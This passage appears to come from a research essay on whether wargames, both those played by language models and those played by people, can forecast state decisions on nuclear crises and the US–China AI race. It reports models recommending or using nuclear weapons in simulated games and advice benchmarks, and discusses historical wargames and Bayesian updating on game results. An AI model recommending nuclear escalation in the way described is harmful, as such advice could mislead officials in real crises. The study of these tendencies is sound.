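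GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The side with more territory at the deadline wins. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not account for the whole increase.

The rules alone cannot explain how far the models escalated. In a scenario about keeping allies loyal, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Under the same rules, a 16-turn game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities.

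### Where the escalation comes from

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) traces the escalation to the text models learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve, and experts have written much less about how to end a limited nuclear war or accept a defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on their enemies believing them. Officials express their doubts in private, and little of that reaches the training text. A model trained on this text might reflect a government's public threats more than its private deliberations.

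Companies also adjust their models using people's ratings of the answers, and Payne suspects this may have taught GPT-5.2 to avoid escalation until a deadline meant it would lose by holding back.

League and Dawson suspect that the design of these games influences whether AI players escalate. In their own game, the AI players for two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, first set their own aims and described their moves in their own words. The two sides avoided war, although there were nuclear demonstrations short of use. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, they gave Red an explicit objective, to resolve the border dispute on its own terms, and the game escalated to nuclear use.

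They ran each version only a few times and do not claim to have settled the question. Payne's game had both a menu of moves and set goals, so they cannot tell which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model and a single scenario, with either a menu or free-form moves, and with goals set by either the game or the players. Comparing the four combinations would show whether goals or menus matter on their own, or only together.

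Having models choose from a menu does not seem to be enough to make them recommend nuclear use often. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) had eight models advise states in 151 scenarios by choosing from short lists of options. In the crisis scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, though models recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22%.

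Those figures are shares of answers, while Payne's 95% is a share of whole games, in which the two sides together made about 31 choices on average. If each choice independently had a 2% chance of being nuclear use, about 47% of games of that length would include it. Game length therefore explains only part of the gap. The rest could come from the score, the live opponent, the deadlines or differences between the models.

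Training text and game rules probably combine to shape how a model plays. A model may learn from the text that states prevail by making bigger threats, while the objective it is given determines whether it tries to prevail. But training text alone cannot explain League and Dawson's result, if it holds up, because the instructions to Red's players changed while the text they were trained on stayed the same.

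Panda and Reddie also have a more basic objection. They regard wargames as a way to study human judgement under pressure, so they call it a "category error" to treat a game between models as a substitute. Correcting the models' tendency to escalate would therefore not make them better evidence of what a cabinet would do. They would rather use models to write scenarios, suggest adversary responses, help referees and sort debrief notes. An AI referee would also need testing, since a model that has learned to predict that threats work might rule that they do.

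League and Dawson accept that games between models reveal much more about models than about people. They still want to call them wargames, because they expect people and AI systems to make strategic decisions together more often.

### What repetition cannot fix

League and Dawson compare a biased model to a scale with a butcher's thumb on it. Weighing the same steak a hundred times gives a precise weight that is still too high. Running one model a thousand times has the same flaw, because every run has the same bias.

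Running a biased model more times can make a researcher far more confident of a wrong answer. Suppose real leaders would order a strike in 10% of crises of some kind, but a model orders one in 40%. After ten runs, the researcher would typically report a range of about 10% to 70%, which just includes the true rate. After a thousand runs, the range would be about 37% to 43%. Using models from several companies helps only to the extent that their biases differ, and the models have probably learned from much of the same text.

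Finding the bias requires comparing the model with something outside it, such as human players or real events. Past events are an awkward test because the model may have been trained on accounts of them. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic wargames in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. A model that reproduced the Cuban missile crisis perfectly might only be repeating accounts from its training data.

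AI policy offers more recent outcomes to check forecasts against. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) used 1,260 policies to test whether forecasts improve when separate models play the people and organisations involved. Across three families of models, splitting the reasoning among role-players gave worse forecasts than a single prompt that covered the whole question and included concrete precedents. Passing a regulation is very different from a military crisis, but the result is a reason not to assume that role-playing makes a model's forecasts more accurate.

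Language models seem more cautious about nuclear weapons programmes than states have been. When Jensen and colleagues asked whether a state should pursue nuclear weapons, every model advised against it at least 99% of the time. Yet the states in these scenarios included South Africa, which once built nuclear weapons, and nine countries have them today. The models were giving advice, not predicting, but anyone who used them as substitutes for leaders would expect almost no country to have nuclear weapons.

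### Models in an AI race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had models race each other to develop AI as companies rather than states. In each round, a player chooses Safe, which moves it forward by 1, or Unsafe, which moves it forward by 1.5 and gives a larger immediate payoff. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one. The leader wins a prize of 100 but may lose everything if it chose Unsafe along the way. In the medium-risk version, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds has a 30% chance of ending up with nothing.

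Pham and colleagues compared seven models with 340 people who had played the same two-player game in an earlier experiment.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

A researcher who tested only GPT-5-nano would conclude that racers are careful, while one who tested only Gemini would conclude the opposite. GPT-5.4-nano comes close to the human average, but an average doesn't show how people differ. Pham and colleagues sorted the players' moves into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, but all the runs of Claude Opus 5 fell into only two. This lack of variety is a serious flaw for forecasting, because the danger in a race may come from the one leader in ten who behaves unlike the rest.

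People's choices depended more on the rival's previous move than on anything else the researchers measured. The same was true of Claude Sonnet 5, but GPT-5-nano responded mostly to how far ahead or behind it was. If a treaty works by making each side's restraint visible to the other, a simulation using a model that responds little to its rival's last move would underestimate the treaty's effect.

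It is also unclear how well some models understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested one small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time. Larger models probably do better, but a sensible-looking move does not prove that the model worked out the state of the game correctly.

Newer models respond to descriptions of character, unlike the earlier ones that treated pacifists and sociopaths alike. When GPT-5-nano led a race with three to five players, it chose Unsafe about 6% of the time with a cautious character and 63% with a risk-taking one. But this means that whoever writes the description decides much of the result. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), about a simulated dispute over Greenland, warns that a label such as "Denmark" or "Russia" identifies the prompt a model received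 and is not a claim about the country, a caution that also applies to a model playing China.

The language of the prompt can change what a model recommends. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), models play a board game in which a nuclear launch is always the winning move, and only the language varies. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. A model simulating China's leadership might likewise decide differently in Mandarin than in English, and a researcher would have no obvious way to tell which decision was closer to what Beijing would do.

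Agreements between models are harder to study than races because a treaty depends on its terms. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), each player repeatedly chooses between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. When the models could talk, they made up informal rules and appealed to their record of cooperation, although some openly argued for striking first. Those rules were the beginnings of an agreement, but the players could not bargain over terms such as inspections or limits on research.

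Jensen and colleagues asked language models whether a state should cooperate with an agreement limiting nuclear weapons or their spread. GLM, a Chinese model, rejected cooperation in 72% of its answers and Gemini in 69%, while ERNIE, another Chinese model, favored it in 59%. A model's restraint in a crisis is a poor guide to how it would treat such an agreement. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, yet it rejected cooperation more often than most of the others.

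Limiting the models to yes or no also hid some of their more diplomatic answers. When the researchers repeated a few of the arms control questions and added "None of the above", models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions. An experiment on AI treaties should therefore let players write their own terms. It would also need people playing the same game, because Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with the models' choices.

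### Models as advisers

If officials consult a model in a crisis, researchers need to know its own tendencies, whether or not it resembles a leader. These include any bias that would disqualify it as a substitute for a human player. Payne's games are weak evidence that presidents would use nuclear weapons, but better evidence that some models could recommend using them when their instructions stress a deadline and the consequences of losing.

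How much a language model's choices in a wargame matter in a real crisis depends on whether leaders would let it decide or follow its advice. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that leaders will neither hand over decisions about nuclear weapons nor blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons, and the commentary suggests that this was easy because neither would have considered giving AI that authority.

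That argument is persuasive about launch orders, but advice can matter long before anyone gives an order. A president who would never obey a chatbot might still choose among three options that an aide drafted with its help. If the chatbot left out a conditional offer to Beijing, the president might not notice.

The advice may also depend on chance. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, and in the crisis scenarios all five answers matched for only 43% of the questions. For 24%, a model recommended using or threatening nuclear weapons in some answers and neither in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, and five aides each ask it separately, there is a 67% chance that at least one will bring that recommendation to the meeting. The others may not know that asking again could have given them a different answer.

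Experimental wargames could measure how much consulting a language model changes human teams' decisions by giving a model to only some of the teams. Suppose teams without a model order a strike in 10% of games. If teams with one also do so in 10% of games, even a model that often recommends strikes may do little harm, but a rise to 30% would be alarming. The teams would have to use the same system as their government, because its instructions and documents could make it behave differently from the models that Jensen and colleagues tested.

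## Whether role-play and past games have predicted real decisions

Doubts about rules, players and language models would matter much less if decisions in games usually matched the real decisions people later made. Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong tested this by giving disguised accounts of real disputes to people who did not know the outcomes. Other writers have compared individual wargames with the wars that followed. Those cases are more like a crisis between states, but they are harder to interpret because the games people remember are not a representative sample of all those played.

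### A pay dispute, replayed 22 times

Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, used six real conflicts, including a pay dispute between nurses and their managers. The nurses had gone on strike, angry that management was offering them a much smaller rise than it had already given intensive care nurses and junior doctors. Green wrote a short description of the dispute, which a principal negotiator considered fair and accurate.

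Each role-play group had five people: two representing management, two representing the union, and a mediator. They read their own roles, then the description of the dispute, put on name badges and introduced themselves in character. The two sides then arranged their own meetings. If they had not agreed after 30 minutes, they had to accept the mediator's help, a rule that imitated a law that had just come into force at the time of the real strike. Most groups took between 45 minutes and an hour. Each player then marked the group's decision on a list of possible outcomes. Players who had run out of time marked the decision they thought the group would have reached.

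Someone picking from the list at random would have been right 33% of the time. The role-players' decision matched the real settlement in 18 of the 22 groups. Of the people who only read the same material and made a prediction, 15 of 22 were right, as were 7 of 14 game theorists. Two of the role-play groups consisted of people with relevant experience, such as union negotiators, managers and professional mediators. These two groups were the slowest and had not reached agreement after an hour and a half, but both picked the real outcome when Green asked how their talks would have ended.

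The other conflicts were a protest by artists who wanted government money, a proposal for two companies to share a distribution channel, a dispute between American football players and team owners, a steel company's investment decision, and a drug company's handling of one of its products.

| Conflict | Random choice | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
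| Distribution channel | 33% | 5% | 31% | 75% |
| Football pay | 25% | 27% | 29% | 60% |
| Steel investment | 33% | 29% | 22% | 59% |
| Drug company | 20% | 34% | 84% | 76% |
| Nurses' pay | 33% | 68% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 27% | 28% | 37% | 64% |

Acting out the parties' roles seems to improve forecasts more than thinking through each side's position. In *Role thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2009), people who considered each party's position without acting it out made forecasts about as accurate as random choice, which would have been right 28% of the time. Groups who acted out the roles were right 60% of the time. This fits Thomas Schelling's argument that one person cannot reproduce a real exchange between separate minds.

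Most of the unaided forecasters in the table were students with no special knowledge. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, also includes unaided forecasts by experts, which were right only about one time in three. Experts who worked systematically from similar past conflicts were right 45% of the time, and students who acted out the dispute were right 62% of the time.

### How far to trust the 64%

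Role-play beat unaided judgement in all six conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen about one time in 64. But six conflicts are too few to estimate role-play's accuracy precisely. Even if they were a random sample, its true average accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 84%. Running another hundred role-plays of one conflict, such as the nurses' dispute, would hardly narrow that range.

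The conflicts were not a random sample either. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, concedes that researchers may pick conflicts whose outcomes would surprise experts, which makes unaided judgement look bad. The table suggests something like this happened. In the artists' protest and the distribution case, only 5% of unaided forecasts were right, far fewer than random choice would have produced, and people do that badly only when the obvious answer is wrong. In the nurses' dispute, where most readers guessed the outcome, role-play was only three forecasts ahead out of 22, which could easily be luck.

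Green (2004), in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, tested whether the original choice of conflicts had been unfair to game theorists by keeping five of the six and adding three of the kinds game theorists preferred. Across these eight conflicts, game theorists were right 31% of the time, unaided students 32%, and role-players 62%. In the earlier study, the game theorists' lead over students had come from the drug company case. *Role Play Works* reports that without that case, game theorists were right 28% of the time and students 27%.

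Every method benefits from a fixed list of outcomes that always includes the right answer, which a forecaster facing a new crisis would not have. Scores also depend on how finely the list divides the outcomes. In the football dispute, 88% of game theorists correctly expected a strike, but they split evenly among short, medium and long strikes, and only those who picked a long one were counted as right. When Green also tried a score that gave credit for near misses, role-play got 10.5 out of 12 and the game theorists got 2, so the strict marking does not explain the gap between them.

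Much of this evidence comes from a small circle of researchers. Armstrong and colleagues supplied the role-play results for four of the six conflicts. Armstrong also wrote *Assessing Game Theory* (2012), an appraisal of Green's study, which points out that role-play had half the error rate of unaided judgement. In the drug company case, Armstrong made up some details to emphasise how extreme the dilemma was, and nobody played the consumers, so the board had no opponent to react to. That case accounts for more than half of the role-play forecasts, though Green's average gives each conflict equal weight.

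These objections are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the gap is so large and role-play also did well in the conflicts Green added. Acting out a dispute probably does forecast decisions better than thinking about it when there are only a few parties and a few possible outcomes. The advantage seems to fade when there are many parties. From 1908, students at Washington and Lee University held mock conventions to predict whom a political party would nominate for president. In the 12 contests that also had opinion polls, the students and the polls each picked the nominee eight times.

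### Payoffs in place of players

Green's test is weak evidence about formal models, because the game theorists could use any method to make their forecasts. Five students with some training in game theory rated the explanations for the forecasts and found little sign of game theory in most of them. Forecasts whose explanations showed more knowledge of game theory were right 48% of the time, compared with 33% for the rest, but the difference could be due to chance. Armstrong had searched for studies comparing game theory's predictions with real decisions and found none.

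RAND's two recent models of the AI race show what a forecaster has to know before using one. In the simplified version of Abraham and colleagues' model described at the start, a country that accelerated alone always reached AGI first. In the full model, the slower country still wins with some probability *x*, which is less than one half. With *A* and *B* again standing for the values of winning and losing, and *C* for the shared cost of haste, a country that accelerates alone expects (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *C*, compared with (*A* + *B*)/2 if both hold back. Its gain from accelerating alone is the difference:

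(½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *C*

With the same invented numbers as before (*A* = 10, *B* = 4 and *C* = 2), the advice depends on how likely the slower country is to win anyway.

| Slower country's chance of winning | Gain from accelerating alone | Can mutual restraint last? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | No |
| 10% | 0.4 | No |
| 20% | −0.2 | Yes |
| 30% | −0.8 | Yes |

The answer depends on whether the chance is above or below one in six, and nobody can measure it to within ten percentage points. The cost *C* is equally uncertain and equally important. But as in the simplified version, no country gains by slowing down alone, however large *C* is.

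Abraham and colleagues also let the race run for many rounds. AGI may arrive in any of them, and until it does, both countries earn smaller returns from ordinary AI progress. Suppose a country that accelerates alone gains 1 when AGI arrives but loses 0.2 in every round before then, perhaps because haste produces worse products. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any round, the country would expect to lose 1.8 over nine rounds of waiting, so it holds back. If the chance is 50%, it would expect to lose only 0.2 over one round, so it accelerates. Restraint can last even if accelerating is better in the short run, as long as each side threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does, AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, and a permanent race would leave both worse off until it arrives.

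In Root's models, by contrast, repeated rounds strengthen the incentives to compete. In the simplest model, the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but each has reason to sabotage the other, so both do. Adding destabilising "wonder weapons" or the option of a pre-emptive strike also strengthens the incentives to compete. Cooperation on limiting the spread of AGI becomes possible when Root adds dangers that accumulate and threaten everyone, such as misuse or AI that does not do what its makers intended.

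Repetition can sustain cooperation that would otherwise fail in one RAND model, but it makes competition worse in the other. In both, enough shared danger can make cooperation rational. A forecaster still needs to know how dangerous each government thinks the race is. Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the same danger and leave differing perceptions to later work. Role-play lets the two sides perceive the danger differently, but those perceptions come from the players.

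### Vietnam in the games and afterwards

The Pentagon's Joint War Games Agency ran SIGMA, a series of games about Vietnam, from 1962 to 1967. The players included senior officials and generals. According to the archive's description of the *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* (1964), three teams of about 15 people played from 6 to 9 April 1964, and the referees decided outcomes by judgement.

The organisers of the Vietnam wargames wrote down their conclusions before the main escalation of the war. Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, quote a warning from the 1962 game that if American troops went in, "they will be there for some time". In 1964 the game's director thought that North Vietnam could probably absorb any punishment South Vietnam could then inflict through air and commando raids. Kempster (1985), in *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast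 of Failure in Vietnam*, describes another game late that summer in which General Earle Wheeler led the team playing North Vietnam. Wheeler's team responded to American bombing by sending more troops south. When play ended, the Americans were still bombing and South Vietnam was in a worse position than ever.

A few months later the United States began sustained bombing of North Vietnam. The North kept fighting, and Saigon fell a decade later. The match between the games and these events is impressive, and the games reached similar results with different scenarios, players and rules.

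The people who ran the 1964 study doubted from the start that bombing would work, so the game was not an independent check on their opinion. They could not suggest any other strategy that would have prevented a Communist victory. Players also seem to have underestimated domestic politics. In 1966 the referees thought public opinion might matter more than the American team had allowed for.

Most of the forecast concerned what would happen *if* the United States bombed. The games also matched the decision to bomb, since the American teams tried bombing in all of them and the real American government did too. This match is less surprising, because some of the players were the officials who advised on the real decision. Two of them, the CIA director John McCone and the senior diplomat George Ball, lost confidence in bombing after playing. Others, including McGeorge Bundy and General Curtis LeMay,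 dismissed the games as biased. Kempster reports that President Johnson probably read the results of the 1964 study, while Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the games' findings went beyond the defence secretary, Robert McNamara. Whether or not Johnson read them, the government went ahead with bombing after a game in which bombing had failed.

### Looking back at the Pacific and at 1914

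Between the world wars, officers at the US Naval War College played many war games simulating a war with Japan. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the real war, later said that so many people had played it out in so many ways that only the kamikaze attacks came as a surprise.

That is a commander's memory, and it does not identify a forecast anyone made beforehand. If officers played the war in many different ways, some of the games were bound to resemble what happened. Despite all that practice, Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor caught the fleet unprepared. The games may still have been valuable. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, treats knowledge as valid if it corresponds to the world closely enough to help solve problems. Officers who had practised moving and supplying a fleet across an ocean could have learned a lot that was valid in this sense without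 predicting any particular battle.

In the summer of 1961, Hermann and Hermann ran a more controlled comparison, reported in *An Attempt to Simulate the Outbreak of World War I* (1967). They had students at Northwestern University play a disguised version of the July 1914 crisis, using rewritten diplomatic messages and personality sketches of the leaders. They chose the roles by influence as well as rank, so France's included Philippe Berthelot, an official who was running the foreign ministry while the president and premier were away in Russia.

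The organisers already knew that most of the great powers had joined the war within days of Austria-Hungary's declaration against Serbia, so this was not a forecast. They wanted to know whether the simulation would reproduce features of the real crisis, such as how hostile each government thought the others were. Nobody played Serbia, and the simulation had no geography, although distances and borders shaped every army's plans in 1914. The disguise was also imperfect, as a messenger apparently suggested the parallel with the First World War to several players towards the end of one run.

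Hermann and Hermann ran the simulation only twice, too few times to settle much, and described it as a pilot meant mainly to work out how to evaluate simulations.

### Before and after the invasion of Ukraine

In the two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Marine Corps University held a four-day game about the first days of such an invasion. Lacey, Barrick and Barrick (2022) compared the game with the actual invasion in *The Wargame Before the War*, published on 2 March, less than a week into the war. One of the three had run the game, and the other two had played Russia and Ukraine.

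A wargame of Russia's invasion of Ukraine resembled the actual war in many ways. The Russian player tried to reach Kyiv quickly and bring down the government, and held back much of Russia's firepower in the hope of a fast surrender. Russia's quickest advance in the game came out of Crimea, as it did in the war. After three days of simulated fighting, the defences north of Kyiv were still holding. That result was a better guide than the warning, recounted in *War games* (Tollast, 2022), by General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American officer, that Russia could overrun Ukraine in 72 hours.

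The game was badly wrong about the air war. The Russian players concentrated their early strikes on Ukraine's aircraft and air defences, and had virtually destroyed its air force by the third day. The real Russian military spread its strikes over many kinds of target, and on the fifth day Ukraine was reportedly still flying more than 30 sorties a day. Lacey and colleagues also say it is hard for a game to account for leadership like President Zelensky's and its effect on people's will to fight.

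They used a loose standard for what counted as a match, writing that almost everything in the war so far had either happened in the game or come up at length in the players' discussions. Players who spend four days on an invasion will mention most of the things that could happen, and a discussion that covers both a quick collapse and a long defence would match either outcome.

The game also took the invasion as given and did not simulate strategy at the level of national leaders, so it was a forecast of how armies would move once a government had decided on war. It did not test whether players could predict if Putin would invade, which is closer to what people want to know about AI crises.

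The same three people reopened the game in the war's second month, and this time they published a forecast. According to the Modern War Institute's *Wargaming a Long War* (2022), they first expected Russia to wear Ukraine down and occupy the whole country within about four months. They changed their minds during play because the Russian side kept running out of usable forces. They instead forecast a stalemate into early 2023, with Ukraine unable to retake the territory it had lost.

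The game got the balance of forces roughly right. Its broad forecast that Russia would fail to conquer Ukraine was correct, and more accurate than the organisers' own expectation. The second part proved wrong within months, when Ukraine recaptured a large area east of Kharkiv in September 2022 and the city of Kherson in November. The game also got a leader's choice wrong. Its Putin overruled his generals' advice to concentrate on the east and attacked towards Odesa, whereas the real Russian government announced a shift to the east just before the article appeared.

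RAND had been running games about a Russian attack on the Baltic states since 2014, and Russia often did well in them. In *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine* (2023), Gentile, Jackson and seven RAND colleagues compare those games with the Russian army's poor performance in Ukraine. Russian forces had worse equipment, training and supplies than expected. But the games had assumed that Moscow would prepare more seriously for a war with NATO than it did for Ukraine, and that Russian ground forces would greatly outnumber the defenders, so they might still be right about a Baltic war. This defence is reasonable, but organisers can say something similar after almost any failed prediction, because no real crisis exactly matches a game's conditions.

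### Why famous successes do not give a hit rate

Working out how often games are right requires knowing how many there were. Organisers keep many games secret or never write them up, and researchers have little reason to retrieve a game from an archive if it resembled nothing that followed. The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* (1965) mentions that senior officials usually held exercises three or four times a year, which would make about 35 in a decade. If each had only a 10% chance of looking prophetic later, there would be a 97% chance of at least one success, and three or four would be typical, so historians could find several successes to write about even though most games had predicted little.

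A single game can also match real events by chance because it produces so many events of its own. If the players' moves produce 20 notable events, and each has a 30% chance of happening in reality regardless of the game's merit, six will happen on average. Describing only those six afterwards would make the game seem remarkably accurate. Organisers can avoid this by writing down a few predictions beforehand, with a rule for what counts as correct, and then reporting all of them.

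Another distortion is that correct warnings are easy to recognise when people ignore them but may look like false alarms when people act on them. If President Johnson had decided against bombing because of the SIGMA games, nobody could have confirmed that bombing would fail, and the games would probably be obscure today. Green describes another ignored warning at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company whose managers acted out how rival generators would behave in a new market. They ignored the result because it contradicted their beliefs, and later found "to our cost" that it had been right.

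The same problems will affect AI exercises. After 43 runs of Intelligence Rising and hundreds of runs at RAND, some group has probably already played through something like whatever happens next. A fair count of their predictions would also have to include the runs that ended in invasions of Taiwan, stolen models and nuclear strikes that never happened.

### What carries over to AI

A dispute between the US and China over AI meets Armstrong's conditions for using role-play, but the conflicts in Green's tests were mostly about pay and business. Students could settle them in an hour, and the descriptions were accurate because they were based on real events. For an AI crisis, the organisers have to invent the situation, including what the AI can do and what each government knows about it. Even if role-players correctly predicted how leaders would respond to that situation, the prediction might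 be no help in the crisis that actually occurs.

Working from similar past cases, the method that came second in Green's research, is difficult for AI because there are few such cases. Nuclear arms control is an obvious but imperfect substitute, because inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can tell what a data centre is computing.

Role-play is probably most promising for narrow questions with few parties, such as how Beijing would answer a particular American offer to let each country inspect the other's largest data centres. Armstrong suggests about ten sessions for a question like this, five with one description of the situation and five with another, and more if the answers differ. Different people should write the two descriptions independently, because wording can affect decisions in ways the writer did not intend. If China accepted the offer in four of five sessions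 with one description and in one of five with the other, the answer would seem to depend heavily on the description, and the sessions would be weak evidence of what China would do. Green estimated that ten role-play forecasts would cost about as much as 50 hours of an expert's time, most of it spent writing the description. Using senior officials instead of the students assumed in that estimate would cost far more.

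Organisers could also start building a record now. Groups could act out the smaller decisions about AI that the two governments regularly make, such as how to respond to new export controls or whether to sign a joint statement, and publish their predictions beforehand. If random choice would be right 30% of the time and role-play 60%, about 20 decisions would usually be enough to show the difference. This would test role-play on the right governments and subject, but a method that can predict a reply to export controls might still fail to predict whether a frightened government would bomb a data centre.

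## How far a game's result should change a forecast

Nobody has yet scored AI games against the decisions of real governments, so a forecaster who hears that players failed to reach a deal has no track record to consult. The failure can still change the forecast, by an amount that depends on how often talks in the game would fail if the real governments were going to agree, compared with how often they would fail if the governments were not.

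### One failed negotiation

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives the United States and China a 20% chance of signing a binding agreement on advanced AI, then learns that their talks failed in a game. Suppose also that talks fail in 80% of games when the real states would not agree, and in 60% even when they would, because players are short of time. In 100 such situations, talks would fail in 12 of the 20 games where the real states would agree and in 64 of the 80 where they would not. The real states would therefore agree in 12 of the 76 cases where the game's talks failed, so the forecast falls only from 20% to about 16%.

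A game that matched the real states' behavior more closely would change the forecast more. If talks failed in 20% of games when the real states would agree and in 80% when they would not, 68 of 100 games would fail, and only 4 of those would precede an agreement. A failed game would then lower the forecast of an agreement from 20% to about 6%.

Both games have the same 80%, so the difference comes entirely from the other number. An organiser who argues that the failure was realistic is defending only the 80%. The forecaster also needs to know how often the same players would have failed if they had represented two governments that really wanted a deal.

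The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The ratio is 0.75 for the first game and 0.25 for the second. Multiplying the old odds by the ratio gives the new odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, so the first game lowers the odds to about 0.19, which is again a 16% chance. A ratio of 1 would leave the forecast unchanged.

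People find this hard to do unprompted. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review by Collins, covers Philip Tetlock's book on two decades of experts' predictions. Few of the experts considered, without being asked, how probable an event would have been if their own view of the world was wrong. When a result surprised them, those who drew on many ideas ("foxes") changed their minds by about 59% of the amount the arithmetic required, and those with one big theory ("hedgehogs") by 19%. In the second game, where the forecast should drop from 20% to 6%, foxes updating at those rates would stop at about 12% and hedgehogs at 17%.

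Nobody knows how often AI games correctly predict what states will do. Green's role-plays of real disputes were right 64% of the time on average. If a game about an AI treaty were right that often, whether or not the real states would agree to one, a failed negotiation in the game would lower the forecast of a treaty from 20% to about 12%. The drop should probably be smaller, because Green's disputes were simpler.

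With more games, the forecast depends heavily on exactly how many end in failed talks. If talks fail in nine of ten independent games of the first, less informative kind, the forecast drops from 20% to about 4%. If they fail in seven, it rises slightly, to 21%, because seven failures are a little more likely if the real states would agree than if they wouldn't. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that late talks in Intelligence Rising "usually" failed, which could describe either seven or nine failures in ten.

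### Why 43 games are worth about nine

The 43 runs of Intelligence Rising were not independent, because three people facilitated all of them. A facilitator who believes that blockades lead to war will tend to get wars in many of their games. Suppose half of all games end in war, and the results of any two games under the same facilitator have a correlation of 0.3. Learning that one of a facilitator's games ended in war then raises the probability that another did from 50% to 65%.

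If the three had split the games equally, each would have run about 14.3. The standard formula for the number of independent games that would carry the same information is then:

43 ÷ (1 + (14.3 − 1) × 0.3) ≈ 8.6

If the 43 games were split evenly among three facilitators, and the results of each facilitator's games had a correlation of 0.3, they would provide about as much information as nine independent games. If talks failed in 70% of the games, the margin of error would be about 31 percentage points, compared with 14 for 43 independent games. The 0.3 is only an illustration, as nobody has measured the correlation. The actual split was 20 games for Avin, 19 for Fox and 15 for Gruetzemacher, counting shared sessions more than once. Sharing sessions and swapping lessons probably made the three facilitators' results more alike, which would reduce the equivalent number of independent games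 below nine.

Running more games with the same facilitators adds little evidence. Ten times as many games would provide about as much evidence as ten independent games, and no number of games could provide more than that. Spreading the original 43 games over ten facilitators would make them equivalent to about 22 independent games.

New facilitators would not remove a bias in the rules they all use. Suppose the forecaster starts at 20% again and thinks there is an even chance that the rules make talks fail every time, whatever real states would do. Otherwise the game is informative, and its talks fail 20% of the time if the real states would agree and 80% of the time if they would not.

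| Failed games in a row | Forecast if the game is certainly informative | Forecast if the rules may force failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 14.3% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 13.7% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 15.8% |
| 10 | Below 0.001% | 18.4% |
| 20 | Practically zero | 19.8% |

In the last column, the forecast falls at first and then climbs back towards 20%. After ten failures in a row, the forecaster should be about 92% sure that the game's rules force failure, in which case the results are no evidence about governments. A single successful negotiation would rule out that explanation. Intelligence Rising has produced a few agreements, so its rules do not force failure every time, but they could make failure much more common, which would also weaken its results as evidence about governments.

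### When a detailed story feels likely

The arithmetic works only if forecasters can keep their starting estimate separate from the experience of playing. Tetlock found in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that detailed scenarios can inflate probabilities, sometimes so much that the probabilities of the alternatives add up to more than 100%.

Suppose players act out four mutually exclusive futures that cover every possibility, each in a separate game. They put the probability of a treaty at 30%, an informal truce at 35%, an unrestrained race at 50% and a war at 25%. These add up to 140% instead of 100%, so at least one estimate is too high. Scaling them all down proportionally would put war at 18%. A group that played only the war game would have no total to check, and would accept 25% without noticing the inconsistency.

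Scenarios look better in a later experiment. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to receive either no training or about 45 minutes of training in scenarios or in probability. Scenario training taught people to consider more possible futures and to use decision trees. Probability training taught them to start from how often similar things had happened and to average several estimates.

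Mellers and colleagues used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst score. A forecaster who says 90% scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. Scenario training improved accuracy overall, and probability training improved it more. For people working alone, average scores in the first week of a question were 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. In the middle two weeks, people with scenario training averaged 0.40, no better than those without training, while people with probability training averaged 0.36.

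This doesn't overturn Tetlock's finding, because the scenario training included warnings about the biases he had described, such as giving probabilities that add up to more than 100%. The participants also didn't spend four hours playing a president in one particular future. Organisers of AI games can easily apply the lesson by teaching players some probability before asking them what they now expect.

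### The patterns and the events of 2026

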